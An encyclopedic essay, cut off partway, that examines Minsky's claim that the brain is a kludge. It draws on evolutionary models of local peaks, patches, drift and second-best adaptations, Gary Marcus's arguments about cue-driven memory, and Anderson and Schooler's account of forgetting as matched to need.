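# Is the human brain a kludge? Evolved heuristics, cognitive biases and the case against Minsky's remark

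## Minsky's remark and what it would mean for a brain to be a kludge

A kludge (or kluge) is a clumsy solution that works, built from whatever parts were at hand. Engineers use the word for machines and programs, and some writers on the mind use it for the human brain. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a pioneer of artificial intelligence who founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave an often-repeated version of the idea: "I'll bet the human brain is a kludge."

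Evolutionary biology and psychology both bear on Minsky's bet. Evolutionary biologists study how natural selection alters existing structures rather than designing new ones. Psychologists have spent half a century collecting the errors that people make when they judge, remember and choose. Many researchers think it is too hasty to conclude from the two together that people err because evolution built them badly. They explain the same errors as the result of good rules applied in the wrong situations, of biases that prevent worse errors, or of sensible shortcuts in a brain with limited time. Minsky's sentence is too short to make clear exactly what he was betting on.

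### Where the remark comes from

The earliest record of the remark found so far is a message on an electronic board where people at MIT posted things their professors had said. On 10 February 1994 a user called grisha (1994), in *Re: Prof. Wiley*, posted the sentence with only Minsky's name under it, without identifying the lecture or topic. A day earlier abbe (1994), in another message titled *Re: Prof. Wiley*, had mentioned a professor who used the word "kludge" in a lecture, so grisha may have posted Minsky's line mainly because it contained the word.

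The remark may also come from Minsky's own course. In February 1993 jhbrown (1993), in *Minsky, 6.868 Society of Mind*, posted some of his classroom lines, including a joke about psychologists' "physics-envy". A week before the kludge message, nosaj (1994), in *Minsky, 6.868*, quoted him on the number of thoughts people think, a figure "carefully calculated from some data I made up". The next day, in *Re: Minsky, 6.868* (1994), the same poster admitted forgetting Minsky's other good lines. So people were posting from memory, and Minsky liked to joke in class. By the time KGB Report (2014) printed the remark in a list of his sayings, the wording had become "I bet". It still had no source, so the exact wording is too uncertain to base an argument on.

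### What Minsky said at length

Minsky's considered view, which he called the Society of Mind, is much better documented. The prologue of his book of that name, reproduced in Durusau (2013), *The Society of the Mind*, proposes to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself", which Minsky called agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the brain's functions, on this theory, as the work of thousands of specialised sub-systems. In an interview reproduced by organism.earth, Minsky said more bluntly that the mind is hundreds of different kinds of computers, "a lot of stupid things" that together do what we admire in people. He also argued that animals have a collection of mechanisms that each help in some situations, rather than a survival instinct. John Horgan's Scientific American article *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* quotes him on layers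 of learning machines, each of which "has evolved to correct bugs" in the others or to adapt them to the problems of thinking.

That sounds like a kludge, but Minsky did not mean it as an insult. Part of his reasoning came from trying to make computers see. One researcher would look for the surfaces of objects by their texture and shading, another would try something else, and each method worked only some of the time. The group concluded that it had to combine them, which, as Minsky recalls in Edge's *Smart Machines*, seemed "almost immoral" to programmers taught to perfect a single method. Minsky (2008) counted statistics, neural networks and formal logic among the rival approaches in AI, and remarked that most researchers work on one or another "because they think that is the answer". Some researchers suspect that the brain, too, relies mostly on a single learning method, but Minsky thought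 that having many methods is how a mind copes when any one of them fails.

Minsky said two things about evolution that seem hard to reconcile at first, both in video interviews from January 2011. In Web of Stories' *Evolution intervened between psychology and physics*, he explained why psychology will never look like physics. He had once counted some 400 terms for parts of the brain in the index of a neurology textbook, and he expected psychology to need 7,000 principles where a physicist might hope for seven. He attributed this to evolution, whose history he called "a history of immensely funny accidents" in which almost everything could have gone another way.

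Yet in Web of Stories' *A theory of why evolution is a slow process*, Minsky states that "at any moment in evolution almost every gene is almost optimal". He imagines a gene that is active in both the heart and the brain. A mutation that makes the heart pump a little better will probably make some part of the brain a little worse, because selection has already tuned the gene to do both jobs about as well as one gene can. Evolution is slow, he argues, because nearly every gain brings a loss. His solution, which he took from the geneticist Susumu Ohno, is gene duplication. In another Web of Stories recording, he explains that once an animal has two copies of the gene, one can change to suit the heart while the other continues to serve the brain. Duplication also leaves the animal with more parts than before.

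Minsky bet that the brain is a kludge, but he also thought its genes were close to optimal. Whether these two views are compatible depends on what "kludge" means and what "optimal" is measured against.

### What the word covers

The standard definition of a kludge comes from a joke article, Granholm's *How to Design a Kludge*, which the computer trade magazine *Datamation* printed in February 1962. The article gave mock advice to young engineers, along with a spoof etymology, and defined a kludge as "an ill-assorted collection of poorly-matching parts, forming a distressing whole". Granholm insisted that a kludge must work, so even a perverse arithmetic unit "must actually do arithmetic". The design has to be bad enough that the result isn't an ordinary computer, but not so bad that the machine is impossible. He thought the ideal place for kludges to arise was a firm where the people who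 design the input and output devices have never met the people who design the main machine. Several dictionaries credit Granholm with inventing the word, but World Wide Words found its origin less certain.

A 1976 encyclopedia of computer science extends the word to any ill-conceived "and hence unreliable" system that has "accumulated through patchwork, expediency, and poor planning". A contributor copied the entry to the classiccmp mailing list. Granholm's definition concerned how the parts fit, while this one also covers how the system developed. It adds unreliability too, as though that followed from being ill-conceived.

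An ugly program can always give the right answer and a compact one can be wrong, and the philosopher Cherniak applied this distinction to minds six years before anyone posted Minsky's remark. *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (Cherniak, 1988) contrasted the view that the mind is a small set of elegant general principles, which he associated with Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, with the view that it is a patchwork of special-purpose rules, which he called a kludge. He distinguished a kludge from a "quick-and-dirty" procedure, which takes little computation but sometimes gives a wrong answer or none. Cherniak suspected that the mind is both ugly and quick-and-dirty, but he treated these as separate facts. He worried about the ugliness because no one may ever be able to check a patchwork that large.

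### Three claims in one word

Calling the brain a kludge can mean making one or more of three claims: that it has many ill-matched parts, that its design reflects the accidents of its history, and that it performs worse than it could. People who accept one claim tend to assume the others, but the example of heating a house shows that they are separate.

A house might have a gas boiler, a wood stove and an electric heater, from three makers and with unrelated controls. The owner deliberately bought all three in the same week because the gas and the power both fail in winter storms, and no other purchase at that price would have kept the family warmer. The parts are ill-matched, but the combination is not a historical accident and does not fall short in performance.

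The neighbours have a single modern heating system whose components fit perfectly. Its boiler stands in an odd corner of the cellar only because coal once came down a chute there and the pipes still lead to that spot. The rooms are as warm as they would be with the boiler anywhere else.

An architect designed the new house across the road from scratch but chose too small a boiler, so the bedrooms are cold every January. The house performs worse than it could, even though nothing in it is ill-matched or left over from the past.

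Claims about a brain's history, structure and performance also need separate evidence. An anatomist who finds a nerve taking a strange detour has learned something about history but not yet about performance. When a psychologist finds that people misjudge probabilities, that is evidence about performance by one measure, but it doesn't yet show how many parts produced the error. Minsky's longer statements firmly support the view that the brain has many parts and was shaped by accidents. His view of its performance is less clear. "We're too shallow, slow, and ignorant," he complains in Edge's *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, but he was comparing people with what they might one day make of themselves, a more demanding standard than other brains that evolution might have produced.

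### Errors by whose standard?

The claim about performance is the one that psychologists can test with experiments, and discussing it requires two terms. A *heuristic* is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores some of the available information. A visitor to a strange town who eats wherever the crowd is eating follows a heuristic that ignores the menu, the prices and the state of the kitchen. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated standard. The visitor has a bias if he keeps overrating restaurants beside the railway station, which fill up whatever the food is like, because his errors are all in the same direction. The heuristic is distinct from the bias, since the same heuristic might serve him very well in a town without a station.

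To count the errors, we need a *normative standard*, a rule for determining the right answer. For the restaurants, it might be the verdict of tasters who cannot see the crowd. In experiments on judgment, it is often logic or probability theory.

Biologists use a different standard. *Fitness* is expected success in leaving descendants, and an *adaptation* is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Neither definition includes having true beliefs or being happy.

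That leaves at least three ways for a mind to do well: it can hold true beliefs, make decisions that serve the person's aims given what the person knows, or promote reproductive success. A mind can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. Someone who hasn't noticed that the kitchen clock runs ten minutes fast has a false belief about the time every morning, and catches the train because of it. A couple who use contraception because they want no children may have no false beliefs and decide well given their aims, but their decision doesn't promote their reproductive success. An experimenter who marks answers against probability theory and a biologist who counts descendants can therefore disagree about whether a habit is an error without either being mistaken. Much of the dispute over human irrationality has this form, so it helps to ask early which standard a writer is using.

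### Four diagnoses of a flaw

Suppose we agree on a standard, and some trait looks like a flaw by that standard. For example, many people eat more sugar than is good for them, and more than they themselves want to. Why would evolution leave them with such a craving?

One answer is that the craving is a kludge. Its trigger is crude because the tongue detects sweetness, which is only a sign of nourishment. Saccharin therefore sets off the craving while supplying practically no energy. Fullness comes on too slowly to stop someone eating the third biscuit. To establish that the craving is a kludge, though, one would also have to show that a better-matched arrangement was possible and that its drawbacks would not have outweighed its benefits.

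Someone else will answer that the craving is an adaptation and isn't a flaw if we judge it by the number of descendants. Sweet things in the wild are mostly ripe fruit and honey, and ancestors who sought them out got energy that others missed. If that is right, animals whose ancestors lived on meat should care much less for sugar.

The craving might also reflect a *trade-off*, in which improving one feature of a design makes another worse. A weaker craving would lead the eater to pass up energy before a lean season, while a stronger one would cause more tooth decay and weight gain. Any level of craving looks wrong to a critic who considers only one of these harms. Minsky's example of the heart-and-brain gene also relies on a trade-off. Researchers could test this explanation of the craving by checking whether individuals with a weaker craving do worse at something else.

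The most familiar answer is *evolutionary mismatch*, in which a trait that was useful in past environments causes problems in a new one. A strong taste for sugar did little harm when sugar was scarce, but does much more now that it is plentiful. The philosophers Wheeler and Clark describe much of evolutionary psychology as reasoning in this way, from a brain that selection fitted to an ancestral environment to the limitations and biases that result. If this explanation is right, the harm should rise and fall with the supply of cheap sugar, and people who live without it should crave sweetness just as much but suffer no harm.

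More than one of these explanations can be true of the same trait. Mismatch presupposes an earlier adaptation, and a crude trigger may have been well worth having before there were artificial sweeteners to set it off. Methodologists worry that such explanations are too easy to produce. All four can be made to sound plausible for sugar in a few sentences, so plausibility can't decide between them, and only the kludge diagnosis attributes the problem to poor design.

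Calling the brain a kludge also requires a standard of comparison, since "optimal" and "worse than it could be" mean nothing without one. One candidate is a perfectly logical mind, and Cherniak worked out how much computation such a mind would need just to keep its beliefs consistent. He imagined a computer that checks one line of a truth table, the list of every combination of true and false, in the time light takes to cross a proton. Each extra belief doubles the number of lines. Even if the computer had been running since the big bang, it would not have finished checking 138 independent beliefs. Nothing physical could meet that standard, so falling short of it is no sign of bad construction.

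A fairer comparison is with the brain that a competent engineer would design today from scratch. Perhaps an even fairer one is with the best design that evolution could have reached from its starting point. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Why our brains are so clumsy* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose book *Kluge* argues that the mind is a kludge, reads "survival of the fittest" in this last sense, as survival of the fittest of the available options. When Minsky calls genes "almost optimal", he is making the narrowest comparison, between a gene and its own slight variants. A gene can be better than all of those variants while the brain it helps to build falls far short of what an engineer would design, so Minsky could consistently bet that the brain is a kludge and still call its genes almost optimal.

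## Why natural selection can leave a clumsy design in place

In his 1977 essay "Evolution and Tinkering", published in *Science*, the French biologist François Jacob explained why living things can work well and still look badly designed. Jacob thought natural selection was much more like a tinkerer than an engineer, because it can only alter organisms that already exist and have to stay alive in the meantime. An engineer starts with a plan and gets the right materials and tools for it, while a tinkerer has no plan and makes something useful out of whatever string and scraps of wood are in the shed. Jacob applied this to the human brain, comparing the growth of the neocortex over older structures to fitting a jet engine to a horse cart. Neuroscientists no longer believe that evolution stacked new layers on top of an unchanged old brain, so the comparison is anatomically outdated, but the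 argument about tinkering doesn't depend on it.

Two years later, Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their fellow evolutionists of "faith in the power of natural selection as an optimizing agent". They objected that biologists divided an organism into separate traits, told an adaptive story about each, and treated trade-offs as the only limit on perfection. On that approach, even a poor trait counts as the best available compromise. Jacob's tinkerer suggests that a better design may have existed but the population could not reach it.

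### Climbing to the nearest peak

Biologists usually picture the problem as a landscape, an image the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each point on the ground is a possible design, its height is the design's fitness, and neighbouring points differ by one small change. A mutation puts an offspring one step away from its parents. If the step leads uphill, the offspring tends to leave more descendants, and over the generations the whole population moves to the higher spot. At a local peak, the top of a lower hill, every step leads down, so the population stays there even if a much higher hill stands on the other side of a valley.

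Jason Collins uses the same picture to discuss Gary Marcus's book in *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, and remarks that few people would dispute the picture in general. Its main consequence is *path dependence*, which means that earlier steps of evolution limit which designs can be reached later. The human back is a familiar case. McInerney explains in *Good enough* that the spine evolved in four-legged animals as something like a suspension bridge, and our ancestors then stood it on end. He says that 60 to 80 per cent of adults get lower back pain at some point. Our ancestors could not have gone without a spine for a few thousand generations while a better column for walking upright evolved.

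### A patch that blocks the repair

A repair can block a better one, as an invented example shows. An animal has a brain circuit for judging distance, but a wiring fault makes every estimate far too short, so the circuit is useless and its payoff is 0. One mutation adds a patch later in the circuit that lengthens every estimate, which raises the payoff to 6. Another rewires the circuit properly and on its own would give a payoff of 10. If both are present, the patch lengthens estimates that are already correct, so the animal overshoots and the payoff is 4.

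| | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring | 0 | 6 |
| Clean redesign | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the patch appears first. It spreads because 6 is better than 0. An animal later born with the clean redesign also inherits the patch, so it gets 4 while its neighbours get 6, and its line dies out. An animal that loses the patch does even worse, because it is back at 0. If the redesign had appeared first, it would have spread and selection would have eliminated the patch.

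Each change in the example helps without the other and harms with it. Geneticists call this reciprocal sign epistasis, and a landscape cannot have more than one peak unless it occurs somewhere. A lineage can still reach the higher peak if a single birth combines the redesign with the loss of the patch, taking the offspring straight from 6 to 10. If each change happens independently once in a million births, both will happen together about once in a trillion. The wait would be very long, but with fixed odds and unlimited time, the right double mutant will eventually be born.

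### Ely's model of accumulating patches

In *Kludged*, the economist Jeffrey Ely (2011) builds a model in which even unlimited time may not be enough for evolution to fix a clumsy design. He questions whether economists have any reason for their frequent assumption that evolution made the brain efficient at reaching decisions, and that they can therefore ignore how it reaches them. He defines a kludge more narrowly than Granholm does, as "a marginal adaptation that compensates for, but does not eliminate, fundamental design inefficiencies". The patch in the distance circuit fits this definition exactly.

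An organism in Ely's model is a collection of computational steps, and its design is the way it allocates them. The behavioural scientist Merle van den Akker (2021) quotes the rules for how organisms change from a working-paper version. In each period, with probability *q*, the organism becomes more complex and gains two steps. Otherwise it gains none, and mutation may reallocate some of its existing steps. Every gene mutates independently with the same probability, μ, so one round of mutation might alter nothing, a few steps or, in principle, the whole design. Selection then favours whichever variant is more successful today, regardless of where it might lead.

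In Ely's model, patches arise from the way new steps are added. Ely assumes that the organism makes the best possible use of its two extra steps, taking the existing allocation as given. This overstates what evolution can do, because real mutations seldom produce the best use of anything. But in a badly arranged organism, the best use of a new step may well be to compensate for the bad arrangement. The next two steps then have to suit both the original fault and the correction. In the cycle Ely describes, growing complexity exposes a new problem, and a patch deals with the mismatch between the old parts and the new demand. The patch also makes the organism less efficient internally, because it is useful only as long as the fault remains. The organism then needs either more patches or a complete revolution.

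Revolutions are possible in the model but, surprisingly, may never happen. Ely proves that if μ is below 1/6 and *q* is above zero, the organism has a positive probability of being kludged for ever. Its behaviour can stay suboptimal even though arbitrarily large innovations occur infinitely often.

A simplified calculation, which is not Ely's own, shows how organisms with more steps can produce larger innovations and yet be less likely to escape their kludges. It assumes that each step has a one in ten chance of mutating in each period, and that an organism must change at least 30 per cent of its steps at once to escape. An organism with 10 steps must change at least three, and the chance of that is about 7 per cent in each period. An organism with 100 steps typically changes about 10 but must change at least 30, and the chance of that is roughly one in 40 million. An organism with 1,000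 steps typically changes about 100, but it must change at least 300, which is far less likely still.

An organism can keep trying forever and still never escape if the odds shrink this fast. If the chance of escape is 1/4 in the first period, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chances add up to only 1/2, so the organism has at least an even chance of never escaping. If it had stopped growing, the odds would have stayed constant and it would have escaped eventually, as in the distance circuit example. Ely's limit on μ presumably matters for a related reason, since wholesale rearrangement would be routine at a high enough mutation rate.

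Van den Akker concludes that humans will always be kludged. Ely's theorem establishes only a positive probability of this, which could be 90 per cent or a tenth of one per cent, for an organism that follows the model's rules. To apply the idea to people, someone has to identify a particular fault and the patch that compensates for it. Sandeep Baliga and Ely attempted this in *Mnemonomics* (2011), which interprets the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with a project because of what one has already spent on it, as a kludge for memory.

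### How sex can protect a second-best design

A better design can also appear and then be lost. Waldman (1994), in *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, found that in a sexual species this can happen even when its carriers do better than everyone else. He offered this as a possible reason why people make systematic errors, and he called the designs that survive instead second-best adaptations. Dobbs and Molho (2002), in *Evolution and Sub-Optimal Behaviour*, define such an adaptation as a combination of traits that any single change would make worse, so it is another name for a local peak. They also warn that a "second-best" design may rank well below second.

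In the distance circuit example, suppose each female's number of surviving offspring is two plus the payoff of her circuit, so that a patched female has 8 and a female with the clean redesign and no patch has 12. Two animals, a female and a male, are born with the clean combination. Almost all the other animals are patched, so each of the two mates with a patched partner. The clean female has 12 offspring and the clean male's partner has 8, for a total of 20. Each offspring has a one in four chance of inheriting both the new wiring and the absence of the patch from its clean parent. The two clean animals therefore leave 5 clean offspring between them, while an ordinary patched couple leaves 8 patched ones. The better design becomes rarer relative to the patched one in every generation because most offspring of clean animals don't inherit both parts of it.

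With these numbers, the clean design would have to produce more than 24 offspring per female, three times as many as the patched design, before it could take over. Dobbs and Molho show that when two designs differ in two traits and animals mate at random, the inferior design is stable if it is fitter than both mixed types and more than a third as fit as the best. Each further trait halves the share of offspring that inherit the whole design, so the best design has to be 7 times as fit if the two differ in three traits, and 15 times if they differ in four. Dobbs and Molho conclude that most second-best adaptations are probably stable under random mating.

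However, people tend to mate with others who resemble them rather than at random, and Dobbs and Molho show that this makes it harder for an inferior design to survive. If animals with the best design mated only with each other, their offspring would always inherit the whole design, and no inferior design could survive competition with it.

Waldman's result is also limited because many biases come in degrees, whereas the distance circuit either has a patch or lacks one. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2017), in *The Endowment Effect as Blessing*, point out that when a bias can vary by very small amounts and payoffs change smoothly, there may be no second-best adaptations, because some small reduction in bias is always an improvement. In their model of barter, only the type with no biases is stable against every rival.

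Even so, a pair of biases can last a very long time in the model. Under the endowment effect, people value a thing more once they own it, so they trade too little. Under the winner's curse, they fail to ask why the other party is willing to part with the goods, so they trade too much. In barter the two errors roughly cancel out. A child who inherits only one of them does badly, which dilutes the advantage of any unbiased newcomer. The population does drift towards having no biases, but through a long series of tiny reductions in both. This takes at least on the order of 1/*p* steps, where *p* is the share of interactions outside barter in which the biases do harm. Cutting that share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent makes the process about ten times as long. These offsetting biases closely resemble Ely's kludges, and Frenkel and colleagues cite his paper as a predecessor.

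### Flaws too small for selection to remove

Selection can also fail when every step towards a better design is an improvement, if the improvements are too small. Animals die or fail to breed for many reasons unrelated to their genes, so a gene's frequency changes by chance from one generation to the next. Biologists call this genetic drift, and even good mutations are usually lost to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the standard approximation that a new mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population is about twice its reproductive advantage. A mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent, which is large, has about a 6 per cent chance.

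*Evolution of Cellular Complexity* (2020), a draft textbook chapter by the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch, bases a general account of biological imperfection on drift. According to his drift-barrier hypothesis, selection refines a trait until the next improvement would give too small an advantage to overcome drift. That limit depends on the effective population size, *N*, which is the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as it is in the real one. *N* is often far smaller than the actual number of individuals. For species like ours, which carry two copies of each gene, the limit is an advantage of roughly 1/(2*N*). Selection can therefore refine traits further in large populations than in small ones.

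Geneticists commonly put the long-run effective size of the human population at around 10,000, which sets the barrier at a fitness loss of 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent. Selection acts only weakly on a gene variant that lowers fitness by less than that. The limit is sharp, according to Motoo Kimura's standard formula for the fate of a new mutation. In a population of this size, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.001 per cent spreads to the whole population about 80 per cent as often as one with no effect, and a mutation that lowers it by 0.005 per cent does so about 30 per cent as often. At a loss of 0.05 per cent, ten times the barrier, the mutation spreads to the whole population about 24 million times less often than one with no effect.

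So drift can fill a genome with tiny flaws. A thousand flaws of 0.005 per cent each would together lower fitness by about 5 per cent if their effects multiply. But drift is a poor explanation of any single large flaw. If one gene variant made people so bad at judging risks that they left 1 per cent fewer descendants, that loss would be 200 times the barrier, and selection would almost certainly have removed the variant unless something else kept it in place. A mental habit that leads to many wrong answers could still drift freely if it hardly affected reproduction, because the barrier concerns only effects on the number of descendants.

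Lynch thinks chance also explains why cells have so many parts. For example, a protein, A, might do a job alone. Another protein, B, happens to stick to it, which changes nothing at first. But B shields part of A from the effects of mutations that would otherwise make A unstable. Those mutations build up until A cannot work without B. The cell now uses two proteins to do the job A once did alone, and it can't return to using one because losing B would be fatal. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus and others call this constructive neutral evolution.

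The machinery that cells use to build proteins may have grown in this way. The ribosome does the same job in every organism, yet it contains about 54 proteins in bacteria and 79 in eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Bacteria need a few helper proteins to assemble one, while eukaryotes need around 200. An enzyme called RNase P, which trims one kind of RNA molecule, provides a better test. It consists of an RNA and a single protein in bacteria, but has up to ten proteins in eukaryotes. A few species have lost the RNA and use a protein alone. When researchers put this simple version into species that normally use the elaborate one, it caused no apparent harm.

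That experiment comes closer than the other evidence here to demonstrating that needlessly complicated designs persist in nature, although Lynch grants that some biologists credit the extra proteins with other functions. He also admits that, except for gene duplication, no one has formally worked out the conditions that constructive neutral evolution requires. The examples show needless parts rather than bad results, since the enzyme still does its job with the extra parts but uses somewhat more energy. Lynch extends his scepticism to the "baroque and error-prone nervous systems of animals", but his evidence comes from molecules.

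### Ways out of a trap

The landscape picture may exaggerate how easily populations get stuck. A hill on a map has only two horizontal dimensions, but a genome can change in a vast number of ways, and a design is a local peak only if every one of those changes makes it worse. In the distance circuit, a third mutation might make the patch switch off whenever its correction isn't needed. While the wiring was still faulty, the switch would have no effect and the payoff would stay at 6. If the clean redesign then appeared, the patch would switch off and the payoff would rise to 10 without dropping first. Gene duplication, Minsky's way around trade-offs, can open the same sort of path.

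How much extra dimensions help a population escape a local peak depends on how rugged the fitness landscape is. In the extreme case, fitness is completely random, so neighbouring designs are no more similar in fitness than distant ones. If a design has *n* traits that can each take two forms, it has *n* neighbours, and the chance that it is fitter than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1). That chance falls from one in 3 with 2 traits to one in 21 with 20 traits, but 20 traits make over a million possible designs, so about 50,000 of them are still peaks. Extra dimensions help only if similar designs tend to have similar fitness. This is surely true of real organisms to some extent, but nobody has mapped the fitness landscape of a brain to find out how far.

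People who try to evolve computer programs and chip designs have met the same problem in practice. Wagner and Altenberg reviewed this work and found that mutation, recombination and selection do not always improve a complex system. The system also needs what they call evolvability, which means that random changes must sometimes improve it. An ordinary program has little of this, because rewriting a random line nearly always breaks it. Animals have plainly gone on improving for hundreds of millions of years, so their genes must be organised in a way that makes random changes less likely to be harmful. This makes Ely's permanently stuck organism less likely as a model of them.

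Populations can sometimes cross a fitness valley, too. Drift occasionally carries a slightly harmful mutation to high frequency, and a later mutation may turn it into an advantage. In experiments with self-copying computer programs, some mutations that were harmful at first became stepping stones to complex functions. In a 2023 simulation by the biophysicist Ken Dill, evolution could keep crossing fitness valleys only if many different organisms coexisted. The randomness that lets small flaws spread therefore also gives a population some chance of escaping a poor design.

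Learning can help preserve a faulty circuit by making up for its errors. An animal whose circuit underestimates every distance might miss its first few jumps and then learn to allow for the error. *The roots of rationality*, a 2026 preprint by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, treats genetic evolution as one of six processes that fit behaviour to its surroundings. The others, which include learning, development and culture, all work faster. Some of these processes can substitute for one another, so that progress in one makes progress in another less valuable. If learning raised the benefit of the faulty circuit from 0 to 9, a clean redesign with a benefit of 10 would add only one point, and selection for it would be correspondingly weak. Learning can also promote genetic change through the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that animals at first have to learn becomes easier to learn over the generations,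 or even innate.

Bhui and colleagues take a middle position on genes themselves, one that fairly summarizes current thinking. They note that theorists have derived both the economist's axioms of rational choice and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, from models of evolution. But they caution that the picture of a population climbing a hill holds only under restrictive conditions. Adaptation needs variation, heritability and selection, and it can stall if any is lacking. Each trap described above involves a problem with one of the three. Ely's organism lacks the right variant, Waldman's better design doesn't pass to the next generation intact, and Lynch's small improvements give selection too little to act on.

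These models can't show how many kludges a human brain contains. They prove that a population may get stuck under certain payoffs, mutation rates or mating habits, but for the brain these are mostly unknown. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, complained that biologists had argued for years over the power of selection without defining the claim clearly or agreeing on how to test it. They proposed calculating the optimum for a particular trait and comparing real organisms with it, as neuroscientists have since done for some kinds of neural tissue. If a trait fell short of its optimum, that would point to a local peak only if the steps from the ancestral design to the better one would have made the animal worse off.

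## Gary Marcus's evidence from memory, belief and choice

Gary Marcus, then a professor of psychology at New York University, looked for kludges in people rather than in models. His 2008 book *Kluge: The Haphazard Construction of the Human Mind* is still the best-known attempt to show that the mind is one. In an online discussion with readers that September (Edelstein, Umbaugh and Marcus, 2008, *Gary Marcus, Kluge*), Marcus said that evolution is "incredibly stingy" and tends to stick with whatever works, even if another solution would work a lot better. He had come to doubt the evolutionary psychologists' view that the mind was superbly adapted to life in the Stone Age, and wanted to explain why the brain is so clumsy "if evolution is so good".

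### Finding a memory by address or by cue

Marcus's main evidence is human memory, which he compares with a computer's. Suppose someone saves a note that their car is on level 3 of the car park. The computer stores the note at a numbered location, say 5,207, and records that number beside the note's name in a master list. To retrieve the note, it looks up the name, finds the number and reads what is stored at that location. The number of other notes and their similarity to this one don't affect the result. Marcus calls this "postal-code memory", a phrase Jason Collins quotes in *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*.

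We have no master list of our memories and, as Marcus points out in *Total Recall*, a New York Times essay of April 2008, no idea where our brains keep anything. We rely instead on cues that hint at what we are looking for. A driver who parked on level 3 this morning comes back with a few cues, such as the car park, the car and the rain. Each cue tends to bring up whatever memories go with it, and the memory that fits the most cues usually comes to mind. When this goes well, the right answer "pops" up without effort.

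Recall can go wrong when the same cues fit several memories. In a simple model, suppose that each matching cue counts as one point and that a memory's chance of coming to mind is its share of all the points. This morning's parking fits all three cues, and a dry day's parking last week fits two. With one such competing memory, the right one comes up three times in five. With nine, it comes up only one time in seven, because it has 3 of the 21 points. The memory of this morning is no weaker than before, but the driver has parked there more often. Psychologists call this interference. If the driver then walks confidently to level 2, he or she has mistaken another day's memory for this morning's.

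Some forgetting has a similar cause. The memory is still there, but nothing in the present situation calls it up, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Macmillan's *Introduction*, a textbook guide to memory, calls this retrieval cue failure and says recreating the conditions of the original learning can help. Marcus thinks the conditions that matter are often absurd. He cites studies suggesting that people who learn a word while slouching remember it better when they slouch again. He also blames memory for false eyewitness testimony and for skydivers forgetting to pull their ripcords, which by one estimate causes about 6 per cent of skydiving deaths.

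Researchers have found cue-driven memory in snails, flies, spiders, rats and monkeys, which Marcus takes as a sign that we inherited it. He thinks postal-code memory would have served us far better, but that "evolution never discovered the right part of the mountain range", meaning that our ancestors were stuck with a design that small changes could not improve. But we would also expect to find cue-driven memory everywhere if it were the best way to run a nervous system, so finding it in these animals doesn't settle whether evolution missed a better design.

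Addresses alone would not help the driver much either, because someone who wants "that note about the car" still has to get from a vague description to a number. Marcus accepts this and proposes a hybrid modelled on Google, which takes cues from the user and then fetches pages by their location. Ambiguous cues still cause trouble, since a search for "jaguar" brings up both cars and cats. The hybrid's main advantage is that the page the searcher picks comes back exactly as its author saved it, whereas a human memory may come back mixed with others.

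Cues can also connect memories that nobody would have thought to file together, which a plain list of addresses can't do. The University of Geneva's *Content or form?* gives the example of a friend who turns down a dinner invitation because of another appointment. This may remind us of an earlier dinner with the same friend, or of the time we used a sore knee to get out of sports training. The second memory shares no people or places with the invitation, only the idea of an excuse.

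Human memory is also somewhat better organised than Marcus suggests. Big Think quotes him comparing it to a shoebox in which everything is present but disorganised. The University of Bonn's *A mystery of episodic memory solved* (2026) reports that the human brain stores the content of a memory and its context in two separate groups of neurons, which then work together to link them. This is a form of organisation, though not an address system.

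### Does forgetting follow need?

The psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler answered part of Marcus's complaint in 1991, long before he made it. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, they accept that memory often fails, but argue that any system managing a vast store must sometimes fail, because keeping everything within easy reach would take too many resources. The best it can do is give the easiest access to the items its owner is most likely to need.

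Anderson had already turned this into a rule. Schooler and Anderson (1991), in *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?*, explain that he and Robert Milson derived it from assumptions about what memory is for, the resources computation uses and how the world behaves. Let *p* be the probability that a person needs a particular memory now, *C* the cost of considering it and *G* the gain from finding the right one. The system should consider memories from the highest *p* to the lowest and stop when *C* is greater than *pG*. If *C* is 1 and *G* is 50, it should not consider any memory with less than a 2 per cent chance of being the one needed.

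To test the idea, Anderson and Schooler needed a record of what people have to remember from day to day. They couldn't observe this directly, so they used three substitutes. The first was 730 days of New York Times headlines from 1986 and 1987, since readers have to recall what each word refers to. The second was a collection of speech to children, who have to recall what each word means. The third was Anderson's own e-mail from March 1985 to December 1989, since he had to remember something about the sender of each message. In each record, they took stretches of 100 days, or 100 utterances for speech, and looked for what predicted whether an item would appear on the 101st.

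Both frequency and recency predicted whether a word would appear in the headlines. "Reagan" appeared on 52 days of one such stretch, and words that common appeared again the next day about half the time. A word last seen one day earlier had about a 12 per cent chance of appearing, according to the curve that Anderson and Schooler fitted to the headlines. The chance fell to under 3 per cent after 10 days and about half of one per cent after 100. With the figures in the example above, a word would be worth keeping for about a fortnight, or about three months if finding it were worth 200 units instead of 50.

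The curve is a power function, so the odds of needing an item are proportional to *t*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *t* is the time since it last appeared. The exponent *b* was 0.73 for the headlines, 0.77 for the speech and 0.83 for the e-mail. With an exponent of 0.73, the odds drop by about 40 per cent every time *t* doubles, whether from one day to two or from 30 days to 60.

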